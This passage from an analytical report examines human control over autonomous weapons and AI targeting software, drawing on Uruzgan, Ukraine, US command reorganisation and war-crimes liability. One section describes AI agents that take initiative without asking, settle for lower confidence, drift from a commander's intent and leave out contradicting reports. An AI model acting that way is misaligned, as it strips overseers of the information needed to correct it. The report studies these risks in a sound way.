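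It seems best to reserve "the human in the loop" for the person who can permit or refuse the particular attack, and to treat the rest of the organisation as that person's source of information. If the term covers everyone in the organisation, almost any strike has a human in the loop, even one that nobody with the right information had the chance to stop.

### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

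Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people should focus on command instead of control. The older idea of meaningful human control demands that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon for its attacks to count as their decisions. The paper criticises this idea for assuming that machines have little autonomy and that people manage every detail. It argues that as machines do more by themselves, the human role moves from controlling them to commanding them.

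The distinction between command and control comes from Australian military doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. The proposal builds on mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and limits of an operation, assigns roles and monitors progress, while subordinates choose the means.

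For example, a commander might order a group of drones to stop military supplies on a road until dawn, to attack only army trucks, and to stay at least a kilometre from a village. The drones would work out their own routes and choose which trucks to attack. Under a strict version of meaningful human control, the commander would also need enough information and time to decide whether to attack each truck. Under meaningful human command, it could be enough for her to set the purpose and limits of the attack and supervise it.

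The idea fits how officers already work. A battalion commander is still considered in control of her soldiers even though she does not approve every shot. But soldiers can understand the purpose of an order well enough to see when carrying it out would defeat that purpose, and they can ask questions or refuse. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. Trust between a commander and a drone cannot be mutual, as it is between two soldiers, but the commander can learn from tests how reliable the drone is.

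The main objection is that a commander who gives instructions in advance cannot see what changes at the scene. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers and analyses data and a person decides directly. At the fourth, people exercise authority beforehand by designing and authorising the system, which then selects and carries out actions within a defined mission. At the fifth, nobody exercises judgement at the moment of action. Annett and Giordano think the main thing people lose is the chance to deliberate at that moment.

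Civilians can enter the area after the commander has last checked it, as in the earlier example of a 40-minute search. The limits she set may still protect them if the software can distinguish a family car from an army truck.

Uruzgan offers some support to both sides. The commander originally planned to wait until the vehicles were near Khod and then attack them. If he had given that order to autonomous weapons and they had attacked early, he could not have reconsidered when the vehicles turned away. However, a firm rule against attacking anything more than five kilometres from Khod would have prevented the strike. An officer at the higher headquarters told investigators that on an earlier tour he had never let his teams call in air attacks on targets they could not see. Such limits can be more reliable than a tired person's judgement in the moment. But the five-kilometre rule would not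 have saved the passengers if they had driven on towards the village.

Annett and Giordano propose matching the level of autonomy to the risk and requiring human approval at set points, such as before a mission escalates. This is a sensible compromise, though they report no tests of it. The approach also requires a working communications link at those points, or a weapon that waits or aborts when it cannot reach anyone.

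### Deveraux's conditions for using autonomous weapons

Some of these limits could become standard procedure. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that Directive 3000.09 says a good deal about developing autonomous weapons but too little about using them. He proposes a framework with four parts:

- **Certification.** The people who plan for and operate these weapons must train on them and pass a test. A designated organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be in charge of the training and doctrine.
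- **Authority.** Policy must state which level of command can release each weapon. A division or a joint task force might control those that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** Higher headquarters can forbid certain targets or places. For each mission, the staff also work through a checklist that covers routes, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
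- **Accountability.** Commanders remain responsible for the missions they authorise, and units must report and investigate unintended attacks.

Deveraux believes that once a trained and certified staff has properly planned a lawful attack, the army has exercised enough human judgement to launch the weapon, and nobody needs to approve the target again. He warns against giving release authority only to the most senior leaders, because this would turn a tactical weapon into a strategic one that troops could rarely use.

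The framework is useful because it turns vague words into things an inspector could check, such as whether the operator had a certificate, whether the brigade had authority to release that weapon, and whether the order set a time limit. Deveraux also considers a ban on attacking wheeled vehicles that look civilian. This would have protected the vehicles in Uruzgan if autonomous weapons had been used there, but it would also rule out many attacks on supply trucks. He prefers to leave most restrictions to the commander of each mission.

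This flexibility could be dangerous in an emergency. Deveraux thinks soldiers need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overwhelming their position, and he lists desperate situations among those that might justify using autonomous weapons. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan thought they were in such a situation. A checklist would be safer if it required someone to confirm the emergency independently before lowering the standard.

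Experience also suggests that limits on area and time need to be tight. Deveraux describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, an American weapon that could search for its own ground targets. The military developed and tested it successfully but never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search covered a wider area or lasted longer.

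Deveraux also claims that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include all of these steps, but that definition would have the same weakness as Horowitz's operational loop. His four conditions do not depend on it and are more convincing without it.

### When AI agents choose what the commander sees

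So far, people have selected the information that reaches the commander, but AI agents could take over much of that work. In an AI agent, a large language model plans a task, uses sensors and other software to carry it out, checks the results and tries again if necessary. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that such agents can leave people formally in charge while the software does most of the judging.

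Her main example is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Suppose a commander says that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks which. An agent could search all the available video, find a patch of blue in three images that matches the hostage's clothing, and name the most likely truck. Older software would have needed instructions for this kind of search in advance.

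Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful but also move judgement away from people:

- **Initiative.** The agent can send another drone to look, or settle for a lower level of confidence, without asking anyone. It also determines when to ask.
- **Interpretation.** The agent works out what orders and conflicting reports mean. If radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera puts it at 38, the agent may treat them as two measurements of one vehicle.
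- **Goal-directed behaviour.** The agent breaks an order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as conditions change, so it may gradually depart from what the commander meant.
- **Memory.** The agent uses earlier observations to interpret new ones. It might raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern came before an ambush.

If the agent wrongly merges two vehicles into one, the commander sees only one on the screen and has no reason to ask about the other. The commander still makes the final decision, but Davidovic thinks this is not enough. In her view, human judgement has to be a meaningful part of the explanation for the attack.

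She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission is the main reason for the mistake.

Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but thinks that the decisions they made when building and testing the agent are too remote to explain a particular strike if the agent has since changed its plan and its priorities. She also doubts that anyone supervising the agent as it works could follow so many operations in real time without a second AI system to interpret the first.

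The prosecutor analogy fits Uruzgan closely, with the drone crew in the role of the police officer. But the crew were people, so the problem is older than AI agents, and replacing the agents with humans would not necessarily solve it. An agent that sent the analysts' message straight to the ground commander might have helped. Agents could also make the problem worse, because they are fast and because it is hard to reconstruct why they left something out, whereas McHale's investigators could at least question the pilot and the analysts.

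Davidovic's conclusion is also too strong when the person deciding has sources other than the AI agent. If an agent recommends an attack on a truck and the operator can see on her own video that children are climbing into it, her refusal can explain why no attack happened. The argument is much stronger for a commander whose map, video clips and summary all come from the same agent.

It is unclear how widely armies use such agents. Davidovic discusses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language model. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents that would help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain.

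Davidovic thinks it is unrealistic to ban the use of language-model agents for data fusion. She recommends more testing, limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome, and safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. For instance, a fixed rule could require the system to show the commander the original video and every report that contradicts the agent's recommendation, though the commander would still need time to look at them.

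## Does remote control centralise the hierarchy or push decisions down?

Remote control both centralises the hierarchy and pushes decisions down. Live video lets a general on another continent watch a single attack and take charge of it, while cheap drones let a crew of four destroy a vehicle, which once required an artillery battery or an aircraft. Patchy evidence from Ukraine suggests that headquarters there direct infantry very closely but leave most drone attacks to commanders much nearer the crew.

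### What is mission command?

In mission command, subordinates choose how to achieve a superior's purpose. Historians usually trace it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals could not direct distant units by sending messengers on horseback.

A Ukrainian brigade might order its drone company to stop Russian supplies crossing a bridge until Thursday, so that a neighbouring brigade can withdraw, and to keep its strikes away from the village on the near bank. The company's commander would choose the launch sites, times and targets. If the Russians laid a floating bridge two kilometres upstream, she could attack that too without asking, because she would know what the order was for. If the brigade had instead told her which crew should attack which bridge and when, she would have to report the second bridge and wait for a new order.

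This way of commanding depends on competent subordinates, and on superiors who trust them and accept some mistakes. Armies often praise it more than they practise it. General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, admitted that in practice "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do", according to Breaking Defense (2017). He expected an army that micromanaged in combat to lose battles.

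INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the fear of micromanagement is exaggerated. It says this fear made senior leaders reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq, so what worked in one brigade did not spread to the others. The same could happen with drones. If one crew finds a radio frequency that Russian jammers miss, a headquarters that tells every crew to switch will save more drones than one that lets each crew find out for itself. This supports directing methods and equipment from above, but it has little bearing on who should approve a particular attack.

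### Tactical generals

*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes an American four-star general who spent two hours watching a Predator's video of a compound. He saw two insurgent leaders go in and armed men come and go, and concluded that any civilians inside must know what the compound was for. He ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such officers "tactical generals", reversing the "strategic corporal", a Marine general's term for a junior soldier whose actions can affect a whole campaign.

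The general had good reasons to get involved. He would have to answer for civilian deaths, and he knew better than anyone what he wanted the operation to achieve. A senior officer who follows events live can also change the plan when it stops making sense.

Singer's main objection is that nobody was doing the general's own job in the meantime. A captain can decide whether to bomb a compound, but cannot take over strategy. At two hours a target, the general could also have decided on at most 12 strikes a day, even without sleep. By comparison, American software generated roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to an analysis cited in *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep* (DeCamp, 2026).

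Senior officers can also misread what they see. During Operation Anaconda, a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because their plan had put Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near some of his troops on a digital map and berated a subordinate because the troops seemed idle. The troops were fighting groups of irregulars too small to appear on the map.

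When several superiors can watch, their orders may also conflict. A Marine officer in Afghanistan told Singer that one commander had ordered him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and a third to patrol no more than five miles from his base. The officer, a veteran of an earlier war who was willing to risk his career, seized the town. A less experienced officer might well have waited for someone to resolve the conflict. A former Predator squadron commander feared that lieutenants who let distant generals decide for them would later become generals themselves without any experience of making decisions.

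According to Defense One (2017), every improvement in information technology has brought more centralised control. Prussian generals complained about telegrams from headquarters, and American soldiers in the Second World War complained about the radio. The claim is probably too sweeping, since radios also let junior officers call in artillery themselves. Singer's evidence is mostly interviews and anecdotes, which cannot show how often generals interfere or how often their interference helps. In Uruzgan, for example, an early call from the headquarters that had the video could have saved the passengers.

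### Small units with their own sensors and weapons

An infantry company used to see a few kilometres at best. To hit something farther away, it had to ask a higher headquarters for artillery or aircraft, which gave the headquarters a chance to refuse. A Ukrainian company with its own drones can now find a truck 15 kilometres away, attack it and film the result. It needs only permission from its superiors, who can give it in advance.

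Asking for permission can also be dangerous. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that enemies find command posts mainly through their radio and network traffic. It predicts that officers who state their intent and then keep quiet will survive, while those who constantly give detailed orders will not. Rubicon's search for Ukrainian transmissions makes this prediction believable.

The effect of jamming depends on which of a drone crew's two links it cuts, the one to the drone or the one to headquarters. A jammer near the target can cut the drone link and leave the headquarters link working, particularly if the crew reaches headquarters through a buried cable or Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The crew can then still ask for permission, though it may no longer have a picture to send. If the headquarters link fails instead, the crew can still fly the drone but has to act on the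 orders it already has.

Other constraints move decisions back up the hierarchy. Crews share a small number of frequencies, and Jajcay's team lost drones to jamming by its own side. Someone therefore has to coordinate who transmits and when. Long-range attacks also need intelligence that a company does not have. Ukraine's security service, for example, spent about a year and a half planning Operation Spiderweb.

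### What happens in Ukrainian command posts?

Journalists who visit Ukrainian battalion and brigade command posts describe rooms full of screens, where officers watch live drone video and guide infantry through an assault by radio. An officer can warn a squad about two Russians it cannot see, waiting behind the next wall. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, has a module that streams drone video to other headquarters.

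This looks much like Singer's account, except that the person giving directions is more often a battalion commander than a general. It can save lives, but the squad depends on what someone else sees and may learn to wait for instructions.

Ukrainian drone crews seem to have more freedom. The commander who decides on the attack is usually one of the few people working on the mission, but may watch the crew's video from a command post. A headquarters usually assigns a stretch of front and a type of target, and the crew or its immediate commander picks the vehicle to attack. Practice varies between brigades, and nobody appears to have surveyed it systematically.

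A worldwide Starlink failure on 24 July 2025, which lasted about two and a half hours, tested how much crews depend on their headquarters. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, said his forces had carried on with combat missions without video feeds, according to Reuters. But the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that units without an internet connection can hardly fight. Brovdi had reason to sound unworried, and the founder was arguing for giving crews local connections that do not rely on the cloud. Both may be right, because crews can keep following their last orders for a few hours but would probably struggle for a few days.

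Superiors can also make poor decisions despite a steady video feed. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in Ukraine's 47th Brigade, publicly asked to leave his post and accused the generals of wasting lives on senseless tasks. His complaint was about ground operations, which suggests that an army can delegate drone strikes and still control its infantry centrally.

### How an approval rule shapes an army

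Suppose 30 drone crews have to ask headquarters before every attack. Each crew sends four requests an hour, and an approver takes two minutes over each one.

30 crews × 4 requests = 120 requests an hour

120 requests × 2 minutes = 240 minutes of work an hour

One approver can do 60 minutes of work in an hour, so headquarters needs at least four working without a pause. In practice four are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and the queue grows without limit, as it did for the operator with four weapons.

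The table compares three arrangements using the same kind of queueing model. In the first, approvers at headquarters share one queue. In the second, each of ten company commanders handles three crews, and in the third, each crew commander handles one crew. The last column shows what happens when the number of requests doubles, for instance during a Russian assault.

| Who approves | People with engagement authority | Average time from request to decision | If requests double |
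|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, 4 approvers | 4 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Headquarters, 5 approvers | 5 | 3.1 minutes | Grows without limit |
| Headquarters, 6 approvers | 6 | 2.3 minutes | Grows without limit |
| Company commanders | 10 | 3.3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Crew commanders | 30 | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

On an ordinary day, ten company commanders are slightly slower than five approvers at headquarters, because a crew whose company commander is busy has to wait for her even if the other nine are idle. Delegation saves time mainly because a company commander can decide faster, since she has been watching the same road and does not need anyone to explain it. If she takes one minute instead of two, the average time falls to 1 minute 15 seconds, or 1 minute 40 seconds when requests double. The model also leaves out the time it takes to reach headquarters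 and describe the target.

Keeping six approvers on duty around the clock takes 18 people working eight-hour shifts, plus the screens and bandwidth to bring them the video. It also means 120 requests an hour that Russian receivers might pick up. Giving crew commanders the authority adds no posts, because they are already on duty. But the army then has to train 30 people to apply the rules of engagement, and may not notice for weeks if one of them approves any wheeled vehicle as a target.

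A crew commander is also a weaker check than an outsider, because he has seen only what his crew has seen and he wants the attack to succeed. An approver at headquarters may know, for example, that a friendly patrol has just turned onto the same road.

An army can avoid much of the queue by requiring approval only for difficult targets. Headquarters might let crews attack any tank or rocket launcher in a marked area but require them to ask before attacking buildings or civilian-looking vehicles. If the standing permission covers three-quarters of the requests, 30 an hour remain, and two approvers can answer them in an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds. The approvers spend their time on the cases where a second opinion is most useful. This is close to mission command, since the superior sets limits and the crew acts within them.

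The rule is the army's choice. Horowitz calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop for each use of force, so an American commander facing a long queue for approval could also ask for weapons that do not need it.

### Does cheap prediction make people more important?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay set out a theory of how AI affects military organisations. They describe AI as a tool for prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. For example, software that labels a blurry shape as a truck is predicting what a clearer picture would show. A decision also requires judgement, meaning a view of what matters and how much.

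When something becomes cheaper, economists expect the things used with it to become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect data and judgement to become more valuable as prediction becomes cheaper. Suppose software reports a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle is a military truck. Someone has to decide whether that is enough to justify an attack on a road that refugees also use. If the software finds ten times as many vehicles, people will have to make that decision much more often.

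They expect full automation to work well only when the data are good and people can agree clearly on what they want. Missile defence at sea comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but most fighting on land does not, because the enemy hides, spoils the data and changes tactics. An army that relies on AI therefore also needs people to collect data, maintain models and notice deception, which makes the organisation more complex.

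The theory implies that more junior soldiers will have to make hard judgements, since a headquarters cannot make them all. Ukrainian crew commanders are an example. The theory explains why judgement is valuable, but an army may not invest in it. It could instead set the threshold at 90 per cent everywhere and let the weapons attack.

### Could machines end up directing soldiers?

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict that machines will often do the thinking and people will carry out their instructions. Military writers like to compare a person working with machines to a centaur, with a human head in charge of a powerful animal body. Sparrow and Henschke think the minotaur, with an animal's head on a human body, is often a better comparison.

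Their argument depends on which jobs are easier to automate. Software is already good at finding patterns and comparing plans, while robots still struggle to climb stairs, cross rubble or search a house, so an army may automate much of a commander's work before it can replace the infantry. If software plans faster and better than officers, an army that ignores it risks losing to one that uses it.

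Ukrainian operators have trouble driving ground robots round ditches and fallen trees, which fits the physical half of the argument. Evidence for the other half is thinner, because Delta and Maven organise and recommend, and an officer can refuse the recommendation. But the difference between a recommendation and an order may become hard to see. Suppose a tablet gives a drone crew a new target every five minutes, with a route and a launch time, and the company commander rarely changes anything. She is still formally in charge, but she probably couldn't say why the software chose a particular target.

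Soldiers could find this frightening or familiar. Officers have long sent infantry into places the officers could not see, and a squad in Ukraine may already follow spoken orders from a command post with a better view. A person giving the orders can change them on hearing that two of the squad are wounded, but software can do so only if its designers planned for such a report and someone has time to enter it.

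### Does AI shrink staffs?

The third claim is that AI lets armies do the same work with far fewer staff officers. The usual evidence is a US Army corps where 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also reports this figure and calls it a demonstration of the software's power. Because a demonstration is much easier to staff than an invasion, the comparison is loose.

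CSET thinks AI tools could also let fewer staff supply ammunition to the Army's artillery and rocket units and plan each day's air missions, and do both faster, while keeping human judgement. For ammunition supply, software could combine reports from many units and help officers plan deliveries. For air missions, staff traditionally start planning 72 hours ahead.

Both cases describe possible savings, so they are weaker evidence than the Maven figure. CSET also finds that the main obstacle is access to data rather than the software. Much of the data is in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. CSET therefore recommends extra support teams for data and evaluation at the major commands. Those teams would do the sort of new work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect.

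Savings may also disappear if headquarters attack more targets. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the US Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, told a conference in December 2026 that a war with Russia could require 1,500 targets a day. DeCamp quotes him as saying that "you couldn't stuff enough analysts in this entire convention center" to handle that many.

Rough arithmetic suggests he must mean the jobs of the analysts who find and check targets, not those of the people who approve them. If each target takes two minutes to approve, 1,500 a day take 50 hours, which seven people could manage in eight-hour shifts. But if analysts need ten hours to find and check each target, they need 15,000 hours a day, or 1,875 people. Software that cut the ten hours to ten minutes would reduce that to about 32 people. The seven approvers' workload would hardly change, but they would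 be relying on much less human checking than before.

AI therefore probably reduces the number of staff per target. It is much less clear that it reduces the total number of staff. A headquarters that cuts analysts faster than approvers could end up with several people who can approve a target but few who know enough to see why it might need to be rejected. Of the three theories, Goldfarb and Lindsay's seems to fit the evidence best so far.

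### Ukraine's drone branch and its points scheme

Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate military branch in 2024. The branch has its own brigades and regiments, but many drone crews still belong to ordinary army brigades. Its commander, Brovdi, has claimed that the branch makes up only about 2 per cent of the military but accounts for around a third of the targets the military hits. He has an obvious interest in a high figure, and his units also get some of the best pilots and equipment.

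A separate branch can train pilots, test equipment and spread successful methods, the tasks where central direction helps most. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Brovdi's complaint in September 2026 that drone technology can become outdated before an army has finished buying it. But a separate branch also means that crews from two chains of command operate over the same road. An infantry commander who wants a neighbouring crew from the drone branch to stop attacking may have to go through the crew's superiors.

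Ukraine also guides its crews by awarding points. A unit uploads video of a hit, officials check it, and the unit can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1. According to The Guardian, by November 2025 killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points, up from 6, and capturing one with a drone's help earned 120. Earlier lists gave 40 points for destroying a tank.

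The ministry can redirect crews by changing these point values. Suppose a crew destroys a tank on one sortie in ten and kills a soldier on one in two. A sortie against tanks earns an average of 4 points, while a sortie against infantry earned 3 at the old value and earns 6 at the new one. The crew now has a reason to target infantry, although nobody has ordered it to.

The scheme centralises priorities but lets units decide what to buy. A crew that needs more night-vision cameras can order them without persuading a supply officer, and the ministry gets video evidence of what works. However, units that already have many drones earn more points and can buy still more, while a unit on a quiet or heavily jammed part of the front may fall behind. Soldiers have also complained to the BBC about arguments over who made a hit and about crews striking vehicles that were already out of action.

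The points could weaken human approval as well. A crew earns nothing for turning away from a doubtful target, and the commander who approves its attacks may need the points to get next month's drones. No published study seems to have tested whether this leads to more wrong strikes. As a safeguard, people outside the unit could review a sample of all its attacks, including those for which it claimed no points.

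Russia has copied the idea of a separate branch. Its defence minister announced plans for Unmanned Systems Forces in December 2024, and a senior officer said in November 2025 that the branch had been formed. Rubicon combines central control with local freedom. The defence ministry gives it priority for equipment, but its small detachments hunt for their own targets.

### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

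The American plan has grown quickly. On 29 April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) describes this as a permanent organisation, with troops from several services, that carries out one mission within a larger command and reports to it. US Forces Korea, for example, is a sub-unified command that reports to Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii.

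Hegseth did not name the parent command. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that Southern Command had started its own autonomous warfare command a week earlier, and that the Pentagon would not tell reporters whether he meant that one. The lawyers at Inside Government Contracts thought Special Operations Command was the more likely parent because it already housed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and integrates drones. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for that group for fiscal 2027, up from about $226 million the year before.

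By 30 September the proposal had become a full combatant command under a four-star general, on the same level as the commands that run American operations in the Pacific or the Middle East. Hegseth called it the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech that day. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of the buying and organising normally done by the Army, Navy or Air Force. Project Agincourt is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Ryan adds that the command would have its own budget and career paths for officers and enlisted personnel.

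The services have started to reorganise around autonomous warfare. Each will set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an Army memo of 1 October ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army will also form autonomous units in its aviation, armour, artillery, engineer and supply branches, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

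Hegseth wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units, but a new four-star headquarters in charge of budgets and careers concentrates power at the top. Both can happen at once, as with Ukraine's points scheme, if headquarters controls the money and units get more say in what they buy. Authority to approve attacks would presumably stay with the existing geographic commands, since Ryan writes that the new command will support them.

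Even the smaller plan in April worried Human Rights Watch. Verity Coyle, a deputy director at the organisation, said that a sole focus on "maximum lethality", a favourite phrase of Hegseth's, was incompatible with protecting civilians, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A command that measures its success only in hits would have the same problem as a points scheme that rewards only hits.

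The latest plan came in a memo at the start of December. Vincent (2026) reported on it on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* is dated 3 December. The Pentagon is to choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January 2027. It also wants to agree with Congress in December on legislation that would give the command its special authorities.

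Congress may not support Hegseth's command. The Senate Armed Services Committee has its own version in the annual defence bill, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line and career fields but more limited powers to buy equipment. Defense Daily describes support for Hegseth's command in that bill as tenuous and reports that Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has doubts.

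The other difficulty is money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Rogers has said that the planned $350 billion defence version "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*), though he thought one of around $100 billion might pass. The White House budget director has since acknowledged that the larger bill probably won't pass and says the administration will look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

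The president can create a combatant command without a new law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander. According to National Law Review, the special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation. Without those powers, the new headquarters would have a four-star commander and a mission but would still depend on the Army, Navy and Air Force to buy its drones.

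## Who answers for a wrong strike?

It is legally easier to hold a state responsible for a wrong strike than to convict anyone who took part in it. An operator who honestly believed the software's label has usually committed no war crime, which can also make her commander harder to convict. Finding out who knew what can take months, as it has after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### When are the operator, the commander and the state responsible?

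Suppose a drone's software finds a farm truck on a road behind the front and labels it "military truck, 91 per cent". Six farm workers are sitting among the sacks in the back. The battalion commander, annoyed that targets keep escaping, has ordered operators to decide on every alert within 20 seconds. The operator looks at the alert for 14 seconds and approves the strike, and the drone kills all six workers.

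Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. To be guilty, the operator must have meant to attack the people in the truck and known that they were civilians. If she believed the label, she did not know they were civilians, and her mistake is a defence. If she saw the workers climb in and approved the strike anyway, she is guilty regardless of the label.

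In the hard case between these, she notices that some of the sacks are moving and thinks they could well be farm workers, but approves the strike because she has only a few seconds left. She is reckless, meaning she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter and requires her to be aware that the harm will follow in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness alone meets neither standard, but national military law can still punish it. American soldiers, for example, can face a court-martial for negligent dereliction of duty.

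A commander can be guilty of crimes that he neither ordered nor wanted. The Rome Statute makes him liable if troops under his effective control commit a crime, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a much lower bar than the one for convicting the operator, but one of his troops must still have committed a crime. If the operator honestly believed the AI's label, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The less time and information a commander gives his operators, the more likely their mistakes are to be honest, and the harder it becomes to convict him on this basis.

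A prosecutor would then have to charge the commander over his own decision to set the 20-second limit. If he set it after trials in which operators caught most of the mistakes, the prosecutor would have a weak case. If he had read that operators working at this speed missed 65 of every 100 false alerts, and kept the limit anyway, he was arguably reckless. Testing operators with planted mistakes can therefore produce evidence against the commander who receives the results, so commanders have a better excuse if their army never runs the test.

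The state's position is simpler because it is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove what the operator or the commander was thinking. The test is whether the army did everything feasible to verify the target. If the truck was on an open road in good light, and no troops were in danger, a longer look was feasible and the 20-second limit very likely broke the law. The state must then stop the practice and compensate the families. It must also investigate if it suspects a war crime.

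If the workers had been hidden under a tarpaulin in a captured army truck, they might have been impossible to see. The strike could then be a lawful mistake, and the state might owe the families nothing under the laws of war. Governments sometimes pay anyway, without admitting fault. Even when the law is on their side, families have few ways to enforce it. A country's courts usually refuse to hear claims against a foreign state for what its forces did in war.

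### Does human approval close the responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. Its software has reasons for the attack that nobody gave it.

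Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame. The programmers built a system that learns, so they could not predict everything it would do, and they may have warned the army about this. The commander sent the aircraft out, but the more freely it chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choice. The machine cannot take the blame because it cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

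Even when an operator approves the attack, there may still be a gap in responsibility. Sparrow excused the commander because the commander could neither control nor foresee what the aircraft did. An operator with 20 seconds, a blurry picture and a label marked as high-confidence may not be much better placed. Investigators can name her as the person who approved the strike, but it would be unfair to put all the blame on her if she had no real chance to spot the mistake.

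But the commander could easily have foreseen that his operators would get some trucks wrong, even if he could not have known which ones. A hospital director who gives radiologists 20 seconds for each mammogram is plainly responsible for the tumours they miss, despite being unable to predict them individually. The farm truck case therefore has a gap in criminal liability, because a court might convict nobody, but there is little if any gap in moral responsibility.

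A true responsibility gap would require everyone to have behaved reasonably. A drone might kill six civilians even though the engineers tested the software thoroughly, the commander allowed plenty of time, and the operator looked carefully. This can happen with ordinary weapons too, as when a carefully made shell has a faulty fuse. It seems too strict to call a weapon unethical because some of the deaths it causes are nobody's fault.

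Sparrow could reply that a shell does not pick its target, and that an army has less reason to be careful if it knows nobody will be blamed. The point about incentives is serious, but a state could address it by compensating the victims of every wrong strike, whether or not anyone was at fault, so that mistakes always cost it money.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

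One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power station where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the operators in the control room, who thought a valve had closed when it was stuck open. But the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

A more recent case is closer to the farm truck. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A person in a crumple zone takes blame out of proportion to their share of the control,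 but they can still be at fault, as the driver clearly was.

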